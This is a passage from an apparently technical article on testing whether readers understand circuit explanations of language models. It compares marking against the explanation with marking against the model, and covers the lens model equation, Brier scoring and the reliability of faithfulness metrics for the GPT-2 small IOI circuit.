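Reader errors and explanation errors are likely to overlap somewhat, partly because some items cause both. When Mary occurs three times and John twice, a reader may lose count, and the IOI description is also least reliable there. A reader's intuitions may also match the model's output. Under the false explanation that the model copies the first name, "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "John". The model has learned from English text and outputs "Mary". A reader who follows her own sense of English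 instead of the explanation also writes "Mary", so she is marked correct despite misapplying the explanation.

A reader like this can score above *f*, and on a two-option test she does so whenever more than half of her departures from the explanation fall on divergent items. If her errors were independent and *f* was above 0.5, she could do so only by luck. When a reader scores above *f*, the correction returns an impossible value. For example, a score of 0.85 with *f* = 0.8 gives *u* = 1.08. On a long test, this is evidence that the reader was using something other than the explanation.

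Reader errors and explanation errors can also fall on different items. The prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred Courtney and Vanessa are simple sentences, so a reader will rarely misapply the procedure to them, but the procedure itself fails there. If she makes her mistakes on long sentences where the model does follow the procedure, she loses marks for both kinds of error, and the two almost never cancel to give a right answer. Her score will be lower than the independence formula predicts, and the correction will understate how well she read. An examiner can avoid these problems by choosing the items so that the score needs no correction.

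### Graded answers and the lens model

Some tests ask for a number, for example how strongly the model will prefer "Mary" to "John". Exact matches are rare in these tests, so examiners usually report the correlation between the reader's predictions and the model's outputs. Psychologists who study judgment had the same problem in the 1950s. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Kenneth Hammond in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The median correlation between estimates and test scores was 0.47. On its own, that correlation could mean that inkblots carry little information about IQ or that the psychologists used the information badly.

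Hammond analysed the judgments with the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people see the thing they are judging only through imperfect "cues". Hursch, Hammond and Hursch expressed the model as an equation in 1964, and Tucker reworked it in *A suggested alternative formulation in the developments by Hursch, Hammond, and Hursch* (1964). The analyst fits two linear regressions on the same cues, one predicting the true values and the other predicting the person's judgments. The equation then splits the correlation between judgments and true values, *rₐ*, into parts:

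*rₐ* = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √((1 − *Rₑ*²)(1 − *Rₛ*²))

In a comprehension test, the model's outputs take the place of the true values, the factors named in the explanation are the cues, and the reader is the judge.

| Term | Meaning in the lens model | Meaning in a comprehension test |
|---|---|---|
| *rₐ* | Correlation between judgments and true values | How well the reader predicts the model |
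| *Rₑ* | How well the cues, combined linearly, predict the true values | How much of the model's behaviour the named factors can account for |
| *Rₛ* | How well the cues, combined linearly, predict the judgments | How consistently the reader's predictions follow the named factors |
| *G* | Correlation between the predictions of the two regressions | Whether the reader weights the factors as the model does |
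| *C* | Correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained | Whether the reader anticipates behaviour that the named factors miss |

In an invented example, an explanation lists two influences on GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary": the number of times "John" occurs and the distance between the names. The two factors are uncorrelated across the test sentences, and all quantities are standardized. The regression for the model gives the factors weights of 0.64 and 0.48, so *Rₑ* = √(0.64² + 0.48²) = 0.8. The reader thinks distance matters more than the count, and the regression for her predictions gives weights of 0.54 and 0.72, so *Rₛ* = 0.9. *G* is the sum of the products of corresponding weights, divided by *Rₑ* × *Rₛ*, which is (0.64 × 0.54 + 0.48 × 0.72) / 0.72 = 0.96. If *C* is zero, the reader's correlation with the model is 0.96 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.69.

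The reader scored 0.69. She would have scored 0.72 if she had weighted the two factors in the right proportion, and 0.80 if she had also been perfectly consistent. Most of the gap between 0.69 and 1 therefore comes from what the two factors leave out.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model statistics for 259 judgment tasks, such as predicting the weather or a job candidate's success. On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the outcomes (*rₐ*). The averages were 0.79 for how well the cues predicted the outcomes (*Rₑ*), 0.80 for how consistently people used the cues (*Rₛ*), and 0.81 for how well people's use of the cues matched the cues' relation to the outcomes (*G*). People's inconsistency therefore limited their accuracy about as much as the weakness of the cues did. *G* averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks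 with more. If readers of explanations behave similarly, an explanation that names many factors may raise *Rₑ* but lower *G*, and its readers may predict no better than readers of an explanation that names fewer.

#### What the residual term picks up

*C* is positive when the reader's predictions and the model's outputs rise above their usual patterns on the same items. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, call *C* "unmodeled knowledge". For example, the reader might know that GPT-2 small often fails when the object is "the keys", even though the invented explanation does not mention this. If *C* is 0.3, the second half of the equation adds 0.08 in the example above, raising her correlation to 0.77.

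The figures from Karelaia and Hogarth fit this interpretation. *C* averaged 0.03 when experimenters gave people the cues. It averaged 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves and could notice things the experimenters had not recorded. The average was 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts. Interpretability researchers who already know GPT-2 small would probably resemble the experts.

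But *C* can also be positive when the reader has no outside knowledge. For example, if distance matters only when "John" occurs twice, according to the explanation, a linear regression on the two factors cannot represent that rule. If the reader's predictions and the model's behavior both follow the rule, they will deviate from their regressions in the same way, and *C* will rise. Adding the combination of the two factors as a third cue removes this false signal.

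#### What the equation cannot judge

The regressions find the best linear use of the factors that the explanation names, regardless of how it describes their effects. Suppose the invented explanation wrongly states that distance weakens the preference for "Mary", when distance strengthens it. *Rₑ* is still 0.8, because the regression finds the correct direction anyway. If a reader believes the explanation, her weights are 0.72 and −0.54. Her *Rₛ* is 0.9, but her *G* falls to 0.28 and her correlation with the model is only 0.20. The equation attributes the failure to how she weights the factors, although she followed the explanation.

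The remedy is to calculate the explanation's prediction for each item and use it as the only cue. If the explanation combines the factors in the ratio 0.8 to −0.6, its predictions correlate 0.22 with the model's outputs and 0.9 with the reader's answers. Multiplying the unrounded values gives the same 0.20, but it is now clear that the low score is due to the explanation. This method requires an explanation precise enough to yield numbers, and many explanations list factors without specifying how much each one matters.

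The lens model equation also covers the two-option tests discussed earlier if the explanation's answer is treated as the only cue. If the answers are coded as +1 and −1, and each is equally common for reader, explanation and model, the three correlations are 2*A* − 1, 2*f* − 1 and 2*u* − 1. When *C* is zero, the equation becomes 2*A* − 1 = (2*u* − 1)(2*f* − 1), which is the independence formula rearranged. *C* measures how far the errors coincide, and is −0.25, 0 and 1 for the three tests of 100 items in the table above.

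Correlations also miss some errors. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) point out in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* that correlations ignore differences between averages, so a reader whose predictions are all too high by the same amount does not get a lower score. The equation also assumes that a person uses the cues in the same way throughout. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026) criticise this assumption in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* because it hides learning. A reader who grasps the explanation halfway through a test, for example, will look inconsistent.

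#### A case with language models as readers

Researchers have not yet applied the lens model equation to readers of a circuit explanation. The nearest case is *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026), which similarly compares regression weights, but studies institutions instead of a neural network. Weller and Barkett fitted a regression to a bank's past credit ratings. They told five language models which factors were strong, moderate or weak indicators in the bank's decisions, then asked them to rate the applicants. On a balanced set of 600 cases, the regression matched the bank 71.5 percent of the time, while the language models stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

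If *f* is 0.715 and *A* is 0.5, the correction gives *u* = 0.5, so the language models' ratings would have followed the bank's policy no better than chance. Comparing the weights leads to a similar conclusion, since none of the language models scored above 0.21 after receiving the description, on a scale where 1 means identical weighting and 0 means no relation. However, 0.715 is the accuracy of the full regression, and a description that grades factors only as strong, moderate or weak may imply less accurate answers.

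The low *u* may be partly due to readers that understood the description but did not apply it, since they get the same *u* as readers that misread it. Weller and Barkett attribute part of the gap to the language models' resistance to weighting applicants' sex and foreign-worker status as the bank had.

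## Should answers be marked against the explanation, the model or both?

An examiner who has an explanation key and the model's outputs can mark the same answers against either or both. The choice matters only on divergent items, where the two differ. On these items, the examiner credits readers who follow the explanation if marking against the key, or those who correctly depart from it if marking against the model's outputs.

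### Marking against the explanation

An explanation key measures only how well readers followed the explanation, so it suits a comparison between two presentations of the same explanation. If one group studies the IOI procedure as a diagram and another studies it as prose, both should reach the same answers, so the group that scores higher on the explanation key probably had the format that was easier to follow. A model key would usually shrink the difference, because both groups lose marks where the procedure predicts the model's answer wrongly. If the explanation is false, such as that GPT-2 small copies the first name, a model key could reverse the result, because readers who gave up on dense prose and relied on common sense would match the model more often than readers who followed a clear diagram.

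Some studies have directly tested whether people can read an explanation. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) used a single decision tree to approximate a random forest, which combines many such trees. It then asked 46 graduate students questions such as how the single tree would classify a particular patient. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants read about the preferences of invented aliens and recommended something that would satisfy them. Participants had no outside knowledge of the aliens, so they could answer correctly only by using the explanation or by luck.

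An explanation key can credit a good reading even when the explanation is absurd. In one example that Chen and colleagues gave their AI readers, a model states that an elephant weighs about 1 pound. A reader who infers that this model will say an elephant cannot defeat a tiger has understood the explanation well.

The drawback is that a reader can earn full marks for learning a false explanation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model in which race was important. But many variables are correlated, so a variable can matter in the approximation without mattering in the original. Someone who learned the linear model perfectly could still be wrong about what COMPAS uses. Readers also can't rely on plausibility to identify a false explanation.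 In the study by Chen and colleagues, plausibility ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02).

### Marking against the model

People often want an explanation so that they can predict what a model will do. Someone overseeing an automated loan system needs to know which applications it will reject, and she can't learn that from an inaccurate summary, however well she understands it. Doshi-Velez and Kim built this aim into forward simulation, and *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines the correct decision in that task as the AI's actual output. The model's outputs also provide an answer key that is harder to dispute, because running the model settles every item, whereas trained annotators often disagree about what a verbal explanation implies.

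*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) observes that simulation tests bear on both the faithfulness of an explanation and its intelligibility. Such tests can help an examiner judge whether the two together are good enough, but not which is lacking. A reader who correctly applies a flawed explanation loses marks for the explanation's flaws. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this problem in its own coding of participants' written answers.

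Readers can also use outside knowledge to score well against the model key. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the labels that text classifiers would assign. The classifiers were wrong on half of the items, so a reader who always gave the true label would score 0.5. Yet language models that saw only the task description and the class names, with no explanation, scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which required matching at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes.

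In the same study, very different explanations could earn the same score. For a classifier of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against "dentist". Readers' average score was 0.712 with either method. Poché and colleagues tested only AI readers with up to 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning, so stronger ones may make more use of explanations.

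Many studies correct for outside knowledge by subtracting the score that readers achieve without the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a negative difference means the explanation misled the reader. But the difference can't show whether the reader misread a good explanation or correctly followed a bad one. The difference also depends on how predictable the model is. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave in line with its own stated rules. This raised the accuracy of predictions made without seeing those rules from 73.0 to 78.5 percent, which left less room for the explanations to improve accuracy.

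### Marking every answer twice

With both keys, the examiner marks each answer twice and reports reading accuracy (*u*), item agreement (*f*) and prediction accuracy (*A*) together. For example, the explanation and the model might agree on 80 items in a test of 100 two-option items, with the other 20 divergent. Reader P always follows the explanation. Reader S relies on what she already knows about the model and predicts it correctly on 60 of the 80 agreed items and all 20 divergent ones.

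| | Reader P | Reader S |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed items answered correctly, out of 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Divergent items on which she follows the explanation, out of 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Divergent items on which she matches the model, out of 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Score on the explanation key | 100 | 60 |
| Score on the model key | 80 | 80 |

These readers get the same score on the model key. The correction for independent errors doesn't separate them either, because with *A* and *f* both at 0.8 it gives *u* = 1 for both, although the true figure for S is 0.6. The explanation key does separate them, but on its own it would not show how well S predicts the model where the explanation fails.

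On a two-option test, *u*, *f* and *A* are enough to recover the first three rows of the table. Let *a* be the share of agreed items that the reader answers correctly, and *d* the share of divergent items on which she follows the explanation. Then

*u* = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*d*

*A* = *fa* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *d*)

Adding and subtracting these equations gives

*a* = (*u* + *A* + *f* − 1) / (2*f*)

*d* = 1/2 + (*u* − *A*) / (2(1 − *f*))

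For S, *a* = 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75 and *d* = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as in the table. With more than two options, some answers to divergent items match neither key, so the examiner has to report those separately.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) marks answers twice in a study of explanations for a bird classifier, once against the classifier's output and once against the bird's true class rather than the explanation's answer. A participant who recognises the bird but doesn't foresee the classifier's mistake is marked right against the true class but wrong against the classifier's output.

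Double marking shows which answers a reader gave but not why. The reader may have misunderstood the explanation, or understood it and overridden it because she thought she knew better. Overriding the explanation was legitimate if the question asked what the model would do.

### Matching the question to the key

An examiner can ask for the explanation's answer ("According to the explanation, which name comes next?") or the model's ("Which name will GPT-2 small prefer?"). Suppose a third reader, T, knows both the explanation and every exception to it, so she can answer either question perfectly. If the examiner asks the first question but marks against the model, or asks the second but marks against the explanation, T scores 80 on the same 100 items even though she answered every one correctly. She loses marks on the 20 items where the explanation and the model give different answers.

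Published studies word their questions differently, and the wording affects what answers should be marked against. Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, used if-then rules to approximate a neural network that diagnoses depression. They asked participants what they could conclude about a patient "based on the approximation shown above", so the answers should be marked against the explanation. Baer and colleagues asked which class the AI would assign to a curve, which calls for marking against the model.

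Chen and colleagues combined the two in their prompt for AI readers. They asked the reader to guess the model's answer, but to stick to the model's stated reasoning "even if its reasoning and claims are wrong". A reader who follows this instruction will give the answer the explanation implies. Comparing that answer with the model's output is a fair way to test the explanation, as they intended, but would be unfair to the reader if used to test reading ability.

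Readers may answer the wrong question even when the instructions are clear. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told AI readers to reproduce the classifier's labels, including those they disagreed with, the readers' scores generally fell. It is safer to ask, for every item, both what the explanation implies and what the model will do, and to mark each answer against its own key. S could then show that she had understood the explanation before overriding it. If a reader's two answers differ on a two-option item, the reader is predicting that the model will depart from the explanation.

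### Scoring knowledge of an explanation's limits

Knowing when to expect such a departure is a separate skill from reading. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that an approximation of a model near one input is useful only if its recipient knows its limits, including when it breaks down. Reader P follows the explanation perfectly but gives no sign of knowing when it fails, whereas reader T knows exactly when it fails.

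An examiner can test this skill by asking, "The explanation implies 'Mary' here. How likely is it that GPT-2 small will prefer 'John'?" The question should include the explanation's answer because a reader who has the procedure backwards would otherwise think the explanation implied "John", and would report a departure when she expected the model to choose "Mary". The examiner should collect her answer to the reading question first, because the question above reveals the correct answer.

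Xie and colleagues asked a similar question about a question-answering system. Their 50 participants judged whether the system's answers were correct, on items it got right half the time. Participants judged correctly 58.2 percent of the time when they saw only the question and answer, and 63.5 percent when they also saw the system's answers to simpler sub-questions. Even then, they found its failures hard to predict.

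#### Abstention

A test can also let readers decline to predict when they doubt that the explanation holds. Hase and Bansal required a prediction on every item, because free abstention can favour explanations that cover only a few cases. Abstentions are also hard to interpret, since a reader may abstain because the explanation implies no answer, because she doesn't understand it, or because she expects the model to depart from it. The answer sheet therefore needs a separate option for each reason.

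The marking scheme determines when abstaining is worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. A reader who is correct with probability *p* expects *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points from answering, so she should answer only if *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75 percent. If the penalty isn't stated, cautious and bold readers with the same knowledge will abstain on different items.

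#### Confidence ratings

Confidence ratings carry some information about accuracy. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, participants who used one of the explanation methods gave an average confidence rating of 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones, on a four-option scale. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), people predicted a classifier's results and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but the control group was more confident on average than the groups that received more information, and less accurate at any given level of confidence.

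A single rating also combines a reader's doubt about what the explanation implies with doubt about whether the model will follow it. General ratings at the end of a test are even less useful. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the explanations were fully correct, but the correlations were mostly near zero otherwise. To measure how well readers know an explanation's limits, the examiner needs them to estimate, for each item, the probability that the model will depart from the explanation.

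#### A proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is proper if a reader gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. One such rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let *q* be the probability of departure that the reader reports, and let *y* be 1 if the model departs from the explanation and 0 if it does not. Her penalty for the item is (*q* − *y*)². If she believes that the probability is *p*, her expected penalty is

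*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on what she reports, so she does best by setting *q* = *p*. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between *q* and *y* would encourage exaggeration. A reader who believed the probability was 20 percent would minimise her expected penalty by reporting 0.

The average penalties below are for the same 100 items, of which 20 are divergent.

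| What the reader reports | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 on every item | 0.20 |
| 0.2 on every item | 0.16 |
| 0.8 on 20 items, 16 of them divergent, and 0.05 on the other 80 | 0.07 |
| 1 on every divergent item and 0 on the rest | 0 |

The second reader knows how often the explanation fails but not where, so her penalty of 0.16 is a suitable baseline. The third reader's penalty is 56 percent lower, and this reduction measures how much she knows about where the explanation fails.

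The baseline depends on the share of divergent items in the test. If the examiner includes more of them than normal use would produce, readers with a realistic sense of how rarely the explanation fails will report probabilities that are too low. Telling everyone the share beforehand avoids this.

Readers also need some basis for their estimates. When a model explains itself, its stated confidence may help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations improved predictions more when the models reported high confidence, even though that confidence did not indicate whether their answers were correct. The pattern held consistently in leading proprietary models but not in smaller open-weight ones. A circuit description comes with no stated confidence, so its readers would need to be told which inputs researchers had tested it on.

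### Is the explanation key circular?

The explanation key can be used to test whether readers understand what an explanation implies. Readers can fail such a test, just as pupils can fail a test on the plot of a novel. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) used a task of this kind, asking people to verify that an output was consistent with an input and the explanation provided. The key would be circular if the test were meant to show that the explanation is true, because the explanation itself supplies the answers.

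The marking is circular if the examiner uses the readers' own answers as the key. Their reading accuracy is then 100 percent by definition, and every mismatch with the model counts against the explanation.

A high score on the explanation key also doesn't show that readers can predict the model. In Lakkaraju and Caruana's study, participants answered 94.5 percent of questions correctly using the new method's rules. The paper concludes that the rules let people reason accurately about the model, but the example question is about the approximation. The method's approximations matched the network in about 85 percent of cases. If the rules in the user study were equally accurate, the questions were predictions with two options, and readers' errors were independent of the rules' errors, readers with that score would predict the network correctly about 81 percent of the time.

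### Do two keys double the cost?

Using two keys does not double the work of running a test. Readers need to answer only once if the examiner marks the same answers against both keys, and running a small model like GPT-2 small on 100 sentences takes very little compute. Preparing the explanation key takes the most work, especially when several annotators have to judge every item.

A second key, based on the explanation, can save readers' time, because measuring *u* by correcting a model-key score takes about 230 items instead of 60 when *u* and *f* are both 0.8. Asking separate questions about the explanation and the model lengthens the test, but 60 items with two questions each require 120 answers, still fewer than 230. The second key adds little if the explanation and the model agree on nearly every item, but the examiner has to measure *f* to know whether they do.

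### Which key suits which decision?

Doshi-Velez and Kim write that an evaluation should match the claimed contribution, and the same principle applies to the choice of key.

| Decision | Suitable marking |
|---|---|
| Whether a diagram or prose conveys a circuit better | Explanation key |
| Whether a student has understood a published circuit | Explanation key |
| Whether a person can anticipate a model she will oversee | Model key, plus a score for knowing the explanation's limits |
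| Whether to retrain the readers or rewrite the explanation | Both keys |
| Which of two explanations to give to users | Model key for the choice, both keys to find out why one did better |

Someone choosing between explanations needs to know whether an overseer's correct predictions come from the explanation or from her own experience, because the next group of users may not have the same experience. The source doesn't matter to the overseer herself, as long as the test items resemble the cases she will meet.

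Neither key is enough if the decision depends on why the model produces its outputs. *How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that an explanation can match a model's output on every input and still be misleading. For example, it can hide the model's use of a prohibited factor by reconstructing that factor from acceptable ones. The two keys would then agree on every item, so a careful reader would score 100 percent on both and still be wrong about the factors the model uses. To expose that error, the examiner would have to ask about the mechanism, for example what the model would output if an experimenter removed one of its components.

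## Do faithfulness scores tell us how well a perfect reader would do?

On the model key, a perfect reader scores *f*, the share of items on which the explanation and the model agree. Papers on circuits seldom report *f*. They usually report faithfulness scores, such as 87 or 96 percent, but most of these can't replace *f* because they compare average strengths of preference or shares of influence inside the network, and don't measure how often the explanation's answers match the model's.

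### What the usual score averages

Researchers usually start from a margin. On an IOI sentence, this is the logit of the name that occurs once minus the logit of the repeated name, so it is positive when a network prefers "Mary" and negative when it prefers "John". They average the margin over many sentences for the model, for the circuit, and for an "empty circuit" in which they have ablated every component. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, combine the three averages into a normalised score:

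*F* = (circuit's margin − empty circuit's margin) / (model's margin − empty circuit's margin)

An *F* of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and an *F* of 1 means its average margin equals the model's. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version that ignores the empty circuit. The model's average margin was 3.56, and their circuit's differed from it by 0.46, or 13 percent, so they credited the circuit with 87 percent of the model's performance.

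Two networks can have the same average margin and still give different answers, as in this invented example, where the empty circuit's margin is zero:

| | Model's margin | Circuit X's margin | Circuit Y's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Sentence 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sentence 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sentence 4 | −1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| *F* | | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answers that match the model's | | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

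Circuit X has a perfect score but outputs the wrong name on the fourth sentence, while Circuit Y has half that score and matches the model every time.

*F* can also go above 1 or below 0. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that a circuit scoring above 1 does the task better than the full model, and one scoring below 0 does it worse than the fully ablated model. For example, a circuit that leaves out the Negative Name Movers could score above 1 because it lacks the heads that reduce the model's preference for the right name. Such a circuit would match the model less closely than one that scored 1, but it might still choose the same name as the model on every sentence.

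#### Scores over many circuit sizes

MIB ranks methods of finding circuits, so it computes *F* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them, and plots *F* against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and is higher for methods that find components that help with the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so overshooting and undershooting both increase it, and 0 is the best value.

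Mueller and colleagues suggest CMD for explaining everything a model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour. That aim is close to what a comprehension test needs, but CMD is calculated from average margins. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used MIB, describes CMD as comparing the strength of preference for the correct answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for finding components that work against the right answer, because including those components lowers *F*.

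Both measures also depend mostly on circuits too large for anyone to read. Circuits with more than half the connections take up half of the size range, and those with 1 percent or less take up under a hundredth of it. Zhang and colleagues report a CPR of 1.00 and a CMD of 0.05 for Gemma 2 2B on difficult school science questions, which suggests a nearly perfect match. But their circuit with 1 percent of the connections reproduced only 80.3 percent of the model's right answers and 54.4 percent of its wrong ones, or about 70 percent of its answers overall.

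### How the ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers make when they ablate a model, such as whether to remove whole components or single connections, what values to substitute, and whether to treat each position in the sentence separately. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made all the same choices.

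They then rescored the published IOI circuit. Removing connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When they also treated positions separately, which best represents the original hypothesis, the median score rose well above 100 percent. Substituting values from single sentences instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating at every position.

The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins and then took a percentage, but one could instead take a percentage for each sentence and average those. In the invented table, circuit X scores 100 percent by the first method and −22.5 percent by the second, because the fourth sentence scores −300 percent. On the real IOI data, averaging the percentages gave a much higher score than the original method.

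The scores for single sentences varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own margin is close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual sentences. However, these scores measure how much of the model's margin the circuit recovers, and a circuit that recovers 50 percent on one sentence and 150 percent on another still picks the same name as the model both times. It picks a different name only where the percentage is negative.

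They also argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Averages over similar sentences preserve whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. Zeros remove that information, so a circuit tested with zeros must also include the mechanism that makes the model output a name. A circuit tested with averages is enough for a reader who chooses between "Mary" and "John", but a reader who has to write the next word freely also needs an explanation of why the model produces a name.

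### Agreement on the model's right answers and on its errors

Zhang and colleagues directly counted how often circuits gave the same answer as the model. They recorded which of the two names GPT-2 small preferred on 100,000 IOI sentences, and found that it preferred the wrong one on 884. They ran several circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the others. For each circuit, they calculated agreement with the model separately on the sentences the model got right and the ones it got wrong.

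With averages as the replacement values, the published circuit had an *F* of 0.956. It matched 99.5 percent of the model's right answers but only 15.2 percent of its errors. Random guessing between the two names would match about half of the errors. The circuit matches fewer because it usually gives the right name when the model gives the wrong one, which also makes it slightly more accurate than the model. This barely changes an average margin, because the model makes errors on less than 1 percent of the sentences.

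Circuits from three automatic methods had the same problem. They matched 97.3 to 99.1 percent of the model's right answers but 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors. The circuit with the highest *F*, 1.486, matched the fewest errors. This is surprising because all three methods are meant to match the model's full output probabilities, including the ones that lead to its mistakes.

Circuits may reproduce wrong answers less well than right ones because the data used to find them contains too few errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving errors half of the total weight when they searched for a circuit. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. Errors made up 38 percent of the answers to the science questions used to find the Gemma circuit, yet that circuit still reproduced right answers much better than wrong ones.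 The rarity of errors therefore explains only part of the gap.

#### When the gap shrinks

Errors may also be hard to reproduce because they are close calls, where the model scores one answer only slightly above another and a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer that had a similar margin. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same science questions, a circuit with 2 percent of the connections matched the model on 80.0 percent of all right answers, 54.9 percent of errors, and 46.7 percent of the right answers paired with those errors. That circuit was unreliable on close calls in general. On IOI, however, the published circuit matched 94.9 percent of the close right answers but only 14.8 percent of the errors paired with them.

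The gap can also shrink because a circuit gets worse. A small model trained partly on code has a published circuit for completing docstrings, the notes that describe a Python function. The task is to pick the function's next argument from 14 candidates. When the researchers switched from averages to values from single prompts, the gap fell from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mainly because agreement on right answers dropped from 77.1 to 47.2 percent.

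Another docstring circuit, found automatically, had no such deficit. With averages, it matched 69.4 percent of errors and 65.6 percent of right answers. The model gets about 35 percent of these prompts wrong, so we can combine the two rates into item agreement:

| Docstring circuit, with averages | *F* | Agreement on right answers | Agreement on errors | Item agreement (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
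| Published by hand | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% | about 62% |
| Found automatically | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% | about 67% |

An examiner who chose between these circuits by *F* would pick the one that matches the model less often.

#### Restoring what the circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues asked whether the IOI circuit omits heads that cause the errors it failed to reproduce. They searched for attention heads to restore, allowing only a small loss of agreement on right answers, and added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. On 26,000 new sentences, the model made 225 errors. The original circuit reproduced 14.2 percent of them and the extended circuit reproduced 75.1 percent, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent.

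Extensions of the same structure with randomly chosen heads helped less, reproducing between 17 and 41 percent of the errors. A stronger bias towards the repeated name doesn't explain the larger circuit's result either. When the researchers added a constant bias towards that name to the original circuit, strong enough that it lost as many right answers as the larger circuit did, it reproduced only 20.4 percent of the errors.

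A better circuit doesn't help the reader until someone describes the improvement in words. The added heads carry information about the object being given. Replacing the object word with "snack" in the input to those heads restored the right name on 107 of the 137 sentences that the extension gained. But the experiment doesn't show which property of a word like "bone" misleads the model, so a reader who learns only that the object matters still can't predict which objects will cause an error.

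### The ceiling on a reader's score

These agreement rates show how well someone would do if she answered exactly as the circuit does. On randomly chosen IOI sentences, of which the model gets 0.88 percent wrong, she would match the model on

0.9912 × 0.995 + 0.0088 × 0.152 = 0.988

or 98.8 percent of items. On a test with equal numbers of right answers and errors, she would match it on (99.5 + 15.2) / 2, or about 57 percent. The circuit and the reader are the same in both cases, but her score falls by more than 40 points because the examiner chose different sentences.

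The table gives both ceilings for other versions of the explanation. Optimal ablation replaces each missing component with a constant tuned to keep the circuit's output close to the model's.

| What the reader follows | *F* | Random items | Half right answers, half errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, averages | 0.956 | 98.8% | 57% |
| Published circuit, optimal ablation | 0.906 | 99.2% | 55% |
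| Published circuit, values from single sentences | 0.644 | 90.8% | 66% |
| Extended circuit, averages | not reported | 98.7% | 87% |
| Three-step description | none | 99.1% | 50% |

Among the three published-circuit rows, the version with the lowest *F* has the highest ceiling on the balanced test, so *F* is not a reliable way to rank them. Extending the circuit raises the ceiling by about 30 points on the balanced test but leaves it almost unchanged on the random test, because the 106 right answers lost nearly offset the 137 errors gained.

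The last row matters most for a real test, because readers normally study the description. The three-step procedure gives the right name for every ordinary IOI sentence, so it matches all of the model's right answers and none of its errors. On the balanced test, *f* is exactly 0.5, the value at which we can't tell from prediction accuracy how well someone read. On random sentences the ceiling is very high, but a reader could reach it with common sense alone.

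### Completeness and questions about interventions

Some tests ask what the model would do if an experimenter removed a component. A high *F* is weak evidence that a reader could answer such questions correctly from the explanation. When Wang and colleagues removed all of the Name Mover Heads, the model's average margin dropped by only 5 percent because the backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without the backups scored about as well on faithfulness as the published one, but a reader who relied on it would have expected the model to fail.

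They proposed a criterion called completeness to detect such omissions. Let *K* be any set of heads in the circuit, and remove *K* from both the circuit and the model. The circuit is complete if, for every possible *K*,

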